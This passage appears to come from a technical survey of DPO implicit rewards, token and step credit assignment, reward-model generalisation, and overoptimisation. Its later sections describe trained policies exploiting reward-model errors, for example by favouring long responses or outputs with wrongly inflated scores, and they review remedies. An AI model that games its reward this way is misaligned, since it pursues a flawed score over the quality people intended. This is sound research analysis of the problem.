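| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Frozen weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

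Se-DPO's replies were about 20% longer than DPO's, but it still led on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, 47.4% to 38.2%. In a related run with preferences from a different reward model, it scored above 9 on MT-Bench's writing and role-play questions but only 4.5 on reasoning and 3.9 on mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model improved on all three tests. Training with Se-DPO took about 7% longer than with DPO.

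The frozen weights come from the first few percent of training, when the implicit rewards had barely formed, so the gap between frozen and updated weights doesn't prove that weights have to keep changing. Weights from a fully trained DPO model would have been a stronger comparison.

The researchers describe a few responses as evidence about credit. In code, variable names received more weight than comment markers. Character names received extra weight in stories, as did line breaks in some poems, where they are part of the structure. These patterns are plausible, but the researchers did not check the weights against errors at known positions.

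## Using the implicit reward as feedback for each step

TIS-DPO uses the log-ratio between two contrasting models to decide how much each token counts in the loss. Developers can also use a trained model's log-ratios as rewards, either to train another policy or to choose among several answers. The log-ratios give a score for every step, even though the model was trained only on labels for complete responses. These can be preferences between two responses or labels for whether a response reaches the right final answer, which a program can often assign.

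### Token rewards from preferences

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, train a policy with DPO on preferences, freeze it, and use its log-ratios as rewards for PPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), gives each token the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + (\text{response score, if } y_t \text{ is the last token}).$$

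The second term is the usual penalty on the policy being trained, $\pi$. The response score comes from a small explicit reward model, also trained on preferences, and keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were equal and there were no response score, the best policy would be the DPO policy, and PPO would add nothing. Zhong and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.05 and $\beta_2$ to 0.01, which favours a policy with five times the DPO policy's log-ratios, so RTO pushes the policy further in the direction that DPO has already learned. In the two-token example, this would raise the share of Ag from 75% to over 99.9%.

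The experiments started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and used the UltraFeedback preferences. The table shows win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| TDPO | 20.1 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
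| RTO, all rewards paid at the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, DPO total subtracted from the last token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

Most of RTO's gain seems to come from the timing of the reward. Giving the same total reward at the end of the response lowered scores by 5.9 points on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other. In the last row, the subtraction leaves only the response score in the total. This is potential shaping, with the running sum of log-ratios as the potential, so the best policy no longer depends on the DPO model. Results barely changed, which suggests that the log-ratios help PPO learn faster without changing which responses it should prefer.

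That doesn't require the log-ratios to credit the right tokens. Chan and colleagues got most of their gain in dialogue by spreading the score evenly, so a run with the log-ratios shuffled within each response would be a useful control. The comparison with PPO is also imperfect, because PPO's explicit reward model had 8 billion parameters and RTO's had 1 billion.

RTO matched PPO's final result with about an eighth of the data. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred RTO's output to DPO's in 61% of 100 comparisons and to PPO's in 67%. But GPT-4 also preferred the starting model's summaries to PPO's, 59% to 41%, so PPO was a weak baseline there.

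Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect token scores to speed up learning. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of $H$ tokens, a learner that gets only whole-response scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses. With token scores, it can discard every response that shares a bad opening. If a strong model gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, about $A^{\xi+1}$ trials are enough. For $A = 2$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 1$, that means four trials instead of eight. The proof assumes exact token scores, which DPO only estimates.

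### Step rewards from correctness labels

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, and training one normally requires a label for every step. Math-Shepherd, a common baseline, produces these labels by sampling several continuations from each step and checking whether they reach the right answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, label only the complete solution, with $l = 1$ if its answer is right and $l = 0$ if it is wrong. They then fit the implicit reward $\hat r$ of the whole response to that label with the cross-entropy loss

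$$-l \ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)\big) - (1-l) \ln\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r(x,y))\big).$$

Summing the log-ratios over a step's tokens gives the step's score. The method works because of an identity for the running total:

$$\sum_{i \le t} \hat r_i = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The score so far equals an exponential average of the final scores that the reference policy would reach from this point. In the two-token example, the score after A is 0.51. The reference policy would then finish with g or b equally often, for final scores of +1.10 and −1.10. The exponentials of these scores are 3 and ⅓, and the log of their average, ln(½ × 3 + ½ × ⅓), is also 0.51. This lies between the plain average of the final scores, 0, and their maximum, 1.10.

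Yuan and colleagues argue that their scores may be more accurate than step labels from sampling. Counting a step as good if any continuation succeeds overestimates its value, while averaging over a weak policy's continuations underestimates it, and the exponential average falls in between. But the exponential average can still be further from the true value than one of the other two estimates. As with DPO's token rewards, the identity only makes partial scores consistent with the model's own final scores, which may be wrong.

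Correctness labels also create a problem that preferences avoid, because they constrain the reward itself and not just the difference between two rewards. The reward has an upper limit, since the policy can't give a response a probability above 1. If Ag were the only correct response in the example, its implicit reward could not exceed ln 4, or 1.39, even if the policy always wrote Ag. The model would then predict at most an 80% chance that Ag is correct. The limit is much lower with β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues use. On a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly half the time, the average reward of correct responses can't exceed 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035, which implies a 51% chance. The model can still rank responses, because the rewards of wrong ones can fall without limit.

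Yuan and colleagues trained scoring models with four different losses on about 33,000 maths problems, each with eight solutions sampled from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For DPO they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, so even this version used correctness labels rather than human preferences. To test the scoring models, they took 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem from one of three language models and selected the solution whose lowest step score was highest. The table shows how often the selected answer was right, averaged over all nine settings, and how well each scoring model solved problems itself.

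| Scoring model | Accuracy of selected answers | Accuracy as a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, log-probabilities only | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Implicit reward, KTO (a loss for unpaired responses) | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems | 47.8% | |

The three language models averaged 39.1% accuracy with a single attempt per problem. The cross-entropy version slightly beat Math-Shepherd, which needed about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training. The cross-entropy version also worked with only one solution per problem, which leaves DPO no pairs to train on. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO version didn't help, though Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy.

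The model that was best at scoring solutions was the worst at solving problems. A developer who trains a model this way should therefore use it to score solutions and train a separate policy to generate them. The test also measures only how well the model chooses between finished solutions, not whether it identifies the faulty step.

### Updating the reward model during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change, so PRIME, the method introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), keeps training the implicit model during reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and a program checks their answers. PRIME updates the implicit model on the responses and their correctness labels, then uses the model's log-ratios as rewards for the policy's tokens. It requires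 no step labels or separate phase of reward-model training.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME combines the two signals. The credit for token $t$ of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_t^i = \big(\text{outcome}_i - \text{average outcome of the other responses}\big) + \sum_{k \ge t} \big(\hat r_k^i - b_i\big),$$

where the baseline $b_i$ comes from the other responses' token rewards. Because the sum runs to the end of the response, an early token shares the blame for later mistakes. With the log-ratios from the two-token example, A in Ab would receive 0.51 − 1.61 = −1.10 before the baseline, although its own log-ratio is positive. The sum still blames b more, at −1.61.

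Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and report an average gain of 15.1% over the fine-tuned model on reasoning benchmarks. The resulting model surpassed Qwen's instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks, using a tenth of that version's training data. Reinforcement learning with correctness labels alone also improves such models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the token rewards.

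In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared PRIME with GRPO trained on correctness alone. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, PRIME's accuracy was 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than GRPO's for two Qwen models, but 0.3 and 0.6 points lower for two Llama models. The two algorithms also use different baselines, so these small differences may not come from the token rewards.

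PRIME requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes this restriction by fitting log-ratios to pairs of attempts at the same task with a DPO-style loss. *AgentRM* (2025) fits them to numerical progress scores from the environment, and *MT-RewardTree* (2025) fits them to preferences between translations.

### Labelling every partial response

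Gao and colleagues object that training an implicit process reward model constrains only the total log-ratio of a complete response, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of partial responses. Many ways of dividing the total among the steps fit the same labels, so the step scores may reflect formatting or other habits that correlate with success.

The objection applies because the training data contains only a few responses to each prompt. If the total were right for every possible response, the identity above would determine every partial score.

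The remedy applies the correctness label to every partial response, or prefix. Gao and colleagues define the score after $t$ tokens as the average log-ratio so far,

$$v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i \le t} \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the implicit reward model. The loss at each position is $-\ln \sigma(v_t - m)$ if the final answer is right and $-\ln \sigma(-v_t - m)$ if it is wrong. The margin $m$ pushes the two groups further apart.

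The label given to every prefix records whether the whole text ended correctly, not whether each step was correct. In training, these labels are averaged over texts that share a prefix, as they are for PPO's value network. If half of the texts that begin with A end correctly, the loss without a margin pulls the predicted chance of success after A towards 50%. *FreePRM* (2025) also copies the outcome to every step, but treats the copies as noisy labels of whether each step is correct.

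However, dividing the running total by length means that a token can get a reward without changing the probability of success. If that probability stays at 73% for many tokens, the score $v_t$ should stay at 1, so the running total has to grow by 1 with every token, and each token gets a reward of 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their token rewards aren't changes in the probability of success and describe them as a local training signal.

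### Testing the objection

The table compares ordinary implicit models, trained with cross-entropy on whole responses, with prefix-value models. Gao and colleagues trained both on solutions from the same fine-tuned policies, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The first two columns of results give accuracy when selecting among 4, 16 or 64 solutions, and the last two give average scores for locating errors on ProcessBench.

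| Starting model | Selection, whole response | Selection, prefix | ProcessBench, whole response | ProcessBench, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

Training with prefix labels made it easier to locate errors in all four cases, as expected if the objection is right. The gain was much smaller for the largest model, and selection among finished solutions hardly improved except with the smallest model. ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training data, so part of the gain may come from better transfer to a new format.

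The prefix-value models differ from the ordinary ones in their margin, division by length and β, as well as their labels. Removing the margin from the smallest model lowered its ProcessBench score only from 39.1 to 37.0, so the margin explains little of that gain. But removing it also lowered selection accuracy from 28.1 to 26.1, slightly below the 26.3 of a model trained with DPO.

One result fits poorly with the explanation that the main problem is the mismatch between training and use. Training fits the score of all the text so far, but the ProcessBench scores in the table use only the log-ratios of the current step. If the explanation were right, using all the text so far should have worked better, because it is closer to training. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the smallest prefix-value model fell from 39.1 to 32.1, though it still beat the ordinary model's 23.8.

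The evidence for individual tokens is weaker still. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and let the policy finish each branch. Across 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's reward and the correctness of the final answer was 0.02. A low correlation is unsurprising because a single outcome per branch is very noisy, but it doesn't support the token credit. The size of the accumulated score was more informative, ranking a successful branch above a failed one 64% of the time.

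The rewards did help train policies. For Qwen3 8B, GRPO with correctness labels alone reached 33.5% accuracy on the five sets of maths problems, and adding prefix-value rewards raised this to 36.3%. Gao and colleagues then added updates for likely tokens that the policy had not sampled, which the implicit model can score without generating new responses. This raised accuracy to 37.7%.

Runs with the smallest Qwen model show where the gain came from. With the extra token updates in every run, ordinary implicit rewards gave 14.7%, prefix-value rewards 15.4%, and prefix-value rewards with balanced updates of the reward model 16.7%. The change of reward model therefore accounts for 0.7 of the 2.0 points, and balancing for the other 1.3. Balancing gives rare outcomes more weight and shifts each prediction by the prompt's success rate, so the log-ratios no longer have to account for the prompt's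 difficulty. In a run with Llama 3.2 1B without balancing, the reward model's accuracy collapsed towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model.

### Labelling and selecting training pairs

The implicit reward can also be used to create new preference pairs for training the model it came from. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model already trained by DPO on preferences. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the response with the highest implicit reward is paired as preferred with the lowest as rejected. The next round of DPO trains on these pairs, with the current policy as the new reference.

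Without a correction for length, this method favoured long responses. The preferred response in a pair was on average 1,031 characters longer than the other. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to length and choose its size so that the average difference in length is close to zero. They also mix in some of the original preferences, because the implicit reward is sometimes wrong. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.0 points for a model based on Mistral 7B and by 9.4 for one based on Llama 3 8B.

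The process adds no new judgements beyond the replayed preferences, so much of the effect may come from following the original preferences more strongly. In the two-token example, suppose the best policy labels new pairs with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on its own implicit reward. An ideal second round would then raise Ag from 75% to 96%, exactly as halving β in the first round would have done. Real models can gain more because the labels cover responses that weren't in the original data.

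*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses implicit rewards to choose which existing preferences to train on. The method scores both responses in each pair using a trained DPO model and its reference policy, then keeps the pairs where the preferred response leads by the least. Across four preference datasets, training on the selected 10% matched or beat training on all the data in over two thirds of cases, both for explicit reward models and for DPO policies.

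Qi and colleagues' argument that pairs with small gaps produce the largest updates holds for the model that computed the gaps, but they normally train a different one. A new DPO policy is initially identical to its reference policy, so every pair starts with a gap of zero and the same coefficient. The method also ranks gaps by their signed value, so it first selects the pairs where the scoring model scores the rejected response furthest above the preferred one. Some of these are hard cases worth learning from, and others may be labelling errors.

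## Errors on unfamiliar responses and their exploitation

A reward learned from comparisons has to rank responses that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning uses an explicit reward model to score the policy's new responses, and DPO changes the probabilities of all possible responses while training on only a few of them. Both methods therefore depend on how the reward generalises, and both can steer a policy towards responses whose reward is too high.

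### Accuracy outside the training data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two rewards on familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained both on one of three preference datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on the familiar dataset and in over 90% on the unfamiliar ones. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by at most 7%.

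Two further tests changed one thing at a time. In the first, the models were trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but Llama 3 8B wrote new responses. The explicit model did better in both.

A policy also produces new responses as it changes during training, so Lin and colleagues tested how the choice of reward affects a policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, which raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.88% to 10.09%. In two further rounds, the policy answered new prompts, either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward ranked the answers, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. The win rate reached 13.86% with the explicit model and 11.13% with the implicit reward. Both rewards were learned from the same original comparisons,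 so the explicit model's advantage came from how it generalised, not from extra data. The test covered only one small policy, and almost all of the improvement came in the first of the two rounds.

A more recent test, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), found a larger gap. Each task has four responses in different styles and a prompt worded so that only one style fits. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for a Tulu DPO model with the same 8-billion-parameter base. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of the 24 models tested reached 70.0%. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so the results may differ for text from real users. The two Tulu models may also have been trained on different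 preference data.

### Hidden representations and exact tokens

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how the rewards are calculated, the explicit reward from a hidden representation and the implicit reward from token probabilities. To compare the two, they hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer.

In an explicit model, the last layer is the list of weights $u$. After a comparison in which $y^+$ beats $y^-$, one step of training adds $\eta g\,(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$ to these weights. Here η is the learning rate and $g$ is one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. The score of any other response $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$, then changes by

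$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle.$$

The tokens affect this change only through the hidden representations. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a response that means the same as the preferred one can gain reward even if the two share no words.

In an implicit model, the last layer consists of the token vectors, written $U_v$ for token $v$. If both responses are single tokens, the gap between their rewards is

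$$\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) = \beta\, \langle U_{y^+} - U_{y^-},\; h_x \rangle - \text{its starting value}.$$

One step adds $\eta g \beta\, h_x$ to the preferred token's vector and subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's. All other token vectors do not change.

Suppose annotators prefer Yes to No. Let the hidden representation of the prompt plus answer be (2, 1) for Yes, (−2, 1) for No, (1.5, 0) for Certainly and (−1, 0) for Nope. The explicit model's weights move in the direction (4, 0), so the score of Certainly rises by $6\eta g$ and that of Nope falls by $4\eta g$. The model has learned to score Certainly above Nope, although neither appeared in the training data. In the implicit model, the vectors for Certainly and Nope don't move. Their probabilities change by the same factor, so their rewards stay equal.

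Longer responses are more complicated, because every position in the new response interacts with every position in the two training responses. For a position in the preferred response, the effect is proportional to the inner product of the two hidden representations, multiplied by a coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\text{same token}] - p - q + s.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new response's token at the training position, and $q$ is the probability of the training token at the new position. To get $s$, we multiply each token's probabilities at the two positions and add up the products.

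Suppose the policy gives Yes 50%, Certainly 40% and No 10% at both positions, so that $s$ = 0.42. If the preferred and new responses both contain Yes, ρ is +0.42. If the new one contains Certainly instead, ρ is −0.48. Reinforcing Yes then lowers the reward of Certainly, because the two words share a fixed total probability.

Positions in the rejected response have the opposite effect, so training can raise the reward of a paraphrase of a rejected response. When the responses to a prompt are single tokens, these effects change the rewards of all new tokens equally. In longer responses, the tokens follow different text, so the effects can be unequal and reverse a ranking.

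### The single-token theorem

Razin and colleagues prove a theorem for the single-token case. It assumes that:

- the hidden representations stay fixed
- every training response is one token long
- both models are able to rank every training pair correctly
- the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge.

The test responses are single tokens that never appeared as responses in training. Both models eventually fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit model's test accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. This is because it gives both tokens in each test pair the same reward, and a tie counts as half correct.

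The max-margin separator is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that separates every training pair by at least 1. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this separator ranks correctly. How useful this guarantee is depends on the hidden representations. If the starting model represented "Certainly" much like "No", the explicit model would learn the wrong ranking.

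Real training changes the hidden representations, and most common tokens appear somewhere in the data, so an implicit model's accuracy doesn't normally fall to chance. The theorem also covers only new responses, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li (2025) that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

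### A test with paraphrases

To test the theory without fixing the representations, Razin and colleagues used 80 statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which were always preferred, and four expressing disagreement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on paraphrases of the responses.

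| Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses, training and new statements | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrases, training statements | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrases, new statements | 1 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models ranked the paraphrases backwards. The wording probably contributed. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My judgement", and none of the preferred ones begin with "My". Both paraphrases expressing agreement begin with "My response would be", so a policy that has learned to avoid starting with "My" will penalise them, whatever follows. The theory predicts this kind of error, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 0.5.

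### Changes of wording and changes of subject

The larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the chat responses for some of the tests. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

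| Test data | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
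| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit models did better on all four chat tests. They already led on ordinary held-out chat, and paraphrasing lowered both types' scores by about the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones. Translation lowered the explicit models' scores more. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary held-out responses already test a change of wording, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different tokens. That is plausible, but it means the paraphrased and translated tests add little evidence of their own.

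The gap on held-out chat also differs from the near-equal accuracy that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. This may be because Razin and colleagues trained for five passes over a small dataset, until both types of model ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, while Lin and colleagues made one pass for explicit models and two for implicit ones.

The maths results are stronger evidence. After training on maths, explicit and implicit models both reached 97% on RewardMATH. On RewardBench's maths problems, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change of wording, the explicit models reached 98.8% but the implicit ones fell to 51.5%. Implicit models trained on chat judged the same solutions better, scoring 73.7%.

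When the subject changed, implicit rewards often did better than explicit ones. After chat training, they led by 22 points on RewardBench maths and by 8 on code, and tied on RewardMATH. After maths training, they led by 14 on code. On chat, the maths-trained models of both types scored below 50%, which is worse than chance. Razin and colleagues don't know why implicit rewards do better on a new subject. Lin and colleagues may have missed this pattern because their tests covered chat, summaries and question answering, but not mathematics or code. A developer therefore can't assume that an explicit model will generalise better without knowing how the new responses will differ from those in training.

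Several other explanations for the gap failed. Averaging the hidden representations over all tokens in an explicit model didn't remove it, and neither did dropping the reference policy from the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues also reject the idea that implicit models rank poorly because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Generative reward models behaved much like linear-head models, scoring 71.4% on held-out chat and 91.8% on RewardBench maths after maths training. Like implicit models, they get their reward from token probabilities, but they use the probability of a token in the verdict rather than in the response.

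Explicit models also gave responses rewards that were further apart. On held-out chat, the average gap between two responses was 1.01 standard deviations of the rewards for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Larger gaps can help reinforcement learning, which progresses slowly when all responses score about the same, but they don't indicate accuracy. On RewardBench maths, the chat-trained explicit models had an average gap of 1.09 while ranking responses hardly better than chance.

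### When a policy exploits the reward

A reward model can rank most responses correctly and still mislead a policy, because training pushes the policy toward the responses with the highest scores, and some of those scores are wrong. Suppose a reward model in the two-token example scores Ag, Ab and Bg correctly but wrongly gives Bb a score of 4. The table shows what the best policy for that learned reward would do.

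| Policy | Share of Ag | Share of Bb | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25% | 25% | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| Trained with β = 4 | 27% | 42% | 2.28 | 0.59 |
| Trained with β = 1 | 14% | 83% | 3.63 | 0.30 |

The policy improves slightly under a strong penalty. A weaker penalty leads to overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising but the true reward falls below its starting value.

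Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the exploitation of reward model errors in two-stage RLHF. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

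The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains, and $b$ describes how quickly errors outweigh them. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for PPO. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to $n$ = 60,000.

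Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from its starting point. Like stopping early, the KL penalty limited this divergence but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold model was itself a reward model of the same design, so the experiment can't reveal errors that such models share but people don't make.

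### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO's policy and its implicit reward are the same object, so there is no separate score for the policy to exploit. But if DPO with β = 1 learned the wrong reward for Bb in the example above, the policy would still write Bb 83% of the time, as in two-stage RLHF.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this effect on the Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss has no further effect once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

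Performance rose and then fell with all three methods. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference policy. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than the other two methods and showed little or no overoptimisation with the largest model.

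The PPO formula from the earlier study also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the results confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but not that they follow this exact formula.

The policies exploited response length. The implicit reward was more closely related to length in smaller models and in runs with a stronger penalty. But length wasn't the only problem, because adding a length correction to the loss didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

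The training statistics were of little use for detecting trouble. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the policy's win rate. For IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The probability of preferred responses also fell while the policies were still improving, so a fall wasn't a reliable sign of trouble either.

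Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that nobody has compared. The loss leaves these unconstrained, as in the three-action example from Contrastive Preference Learning. They reproduced the effect by training a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. Whether trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC, the network gave substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

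In DPO, gaps in the preference data directly affect the policy's probabilities. A two-stage system has the same gaps, but they affect the reward model first, so the developer can check the reward model's scores on new responses and collect more comparisons before training a policy.

### Later evidence and remedies

Experiments with newer models show the same decline. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell considerably. Stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't give the best policy.

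They argue that DPO and two-stage RLHF both wrongly treat the learned reward as exact. If two responses have nearly equal estimated rewards but one estimate is much less certain, the other response is the safer choice, even if its estimate is slightly lower. Their method, PEPO, approximates this caution by splitting the comparisons into separate parts and training a DPO-style policy on each. It then generates text using the lowest probability that any of the policies gives, rescaled so that the final probabilities add up to one. This favours text to which all the policies give a high probability. If one policy in the two-token example gave Bb 83% and another gave it 10%, PEPO would use the 10% before rescaling.

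The table compares PEPO with two other methods designed to limit overoptimisation. It shows each method's percentage win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, at that method's best point in training.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO (a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy) | DPO plus imitation of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

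Two or three policies were enough for PEPO's win rate to rise and then level off instead of falling. Using more could hurt because each policy had less data. Barla and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many prompts and responses, PEPO needs data covering only the responses of the policy it competes with, whereas the corresponding guarantee for DPO requires coverage of every policy's responses, including bad ones. But agreement between policies does not protect against a bias found throughout the dataset, such as a preference for long answers, because each policy's part of the data will contain it.

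Other remedies change the training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply the loss by a ratio that accounts for the reference policy's distribution. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO models that give long, repetitive answers to simple questions. Its method restricts how training can change the network's weights.

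Nguyen and colleagues also state that direct methods are more prone to overoptimisation than two-stage RLHF. The two scaling studies can't settle this, because they used different models, tasks and measures of quality. DPO's lead over PPO in the earlier film-review experiment counts against the claim. Overoptimisation still occurs without the reward model, but it's unclear whether it gets worse.

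### Testing and reusing a separate reward model

Developers can test an explicit reward model before training a policy on it. They can test an implicit reward on the same comparisons, as Zhou and Li did, but only after training the policy that defines it. The result may also reveal little about that policy, because implicit accuracy is only weakly related to win rate. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that explicit models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

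A developer can also use one explicit reward model to train more than one policy, pick the best of several responses, filter training data, and label new pairs for DPO, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. If the developer finds a flaw in the model, they can correct it and train the policy again. An implicit reward can do much of this too, but scoring a response with it takes two models.

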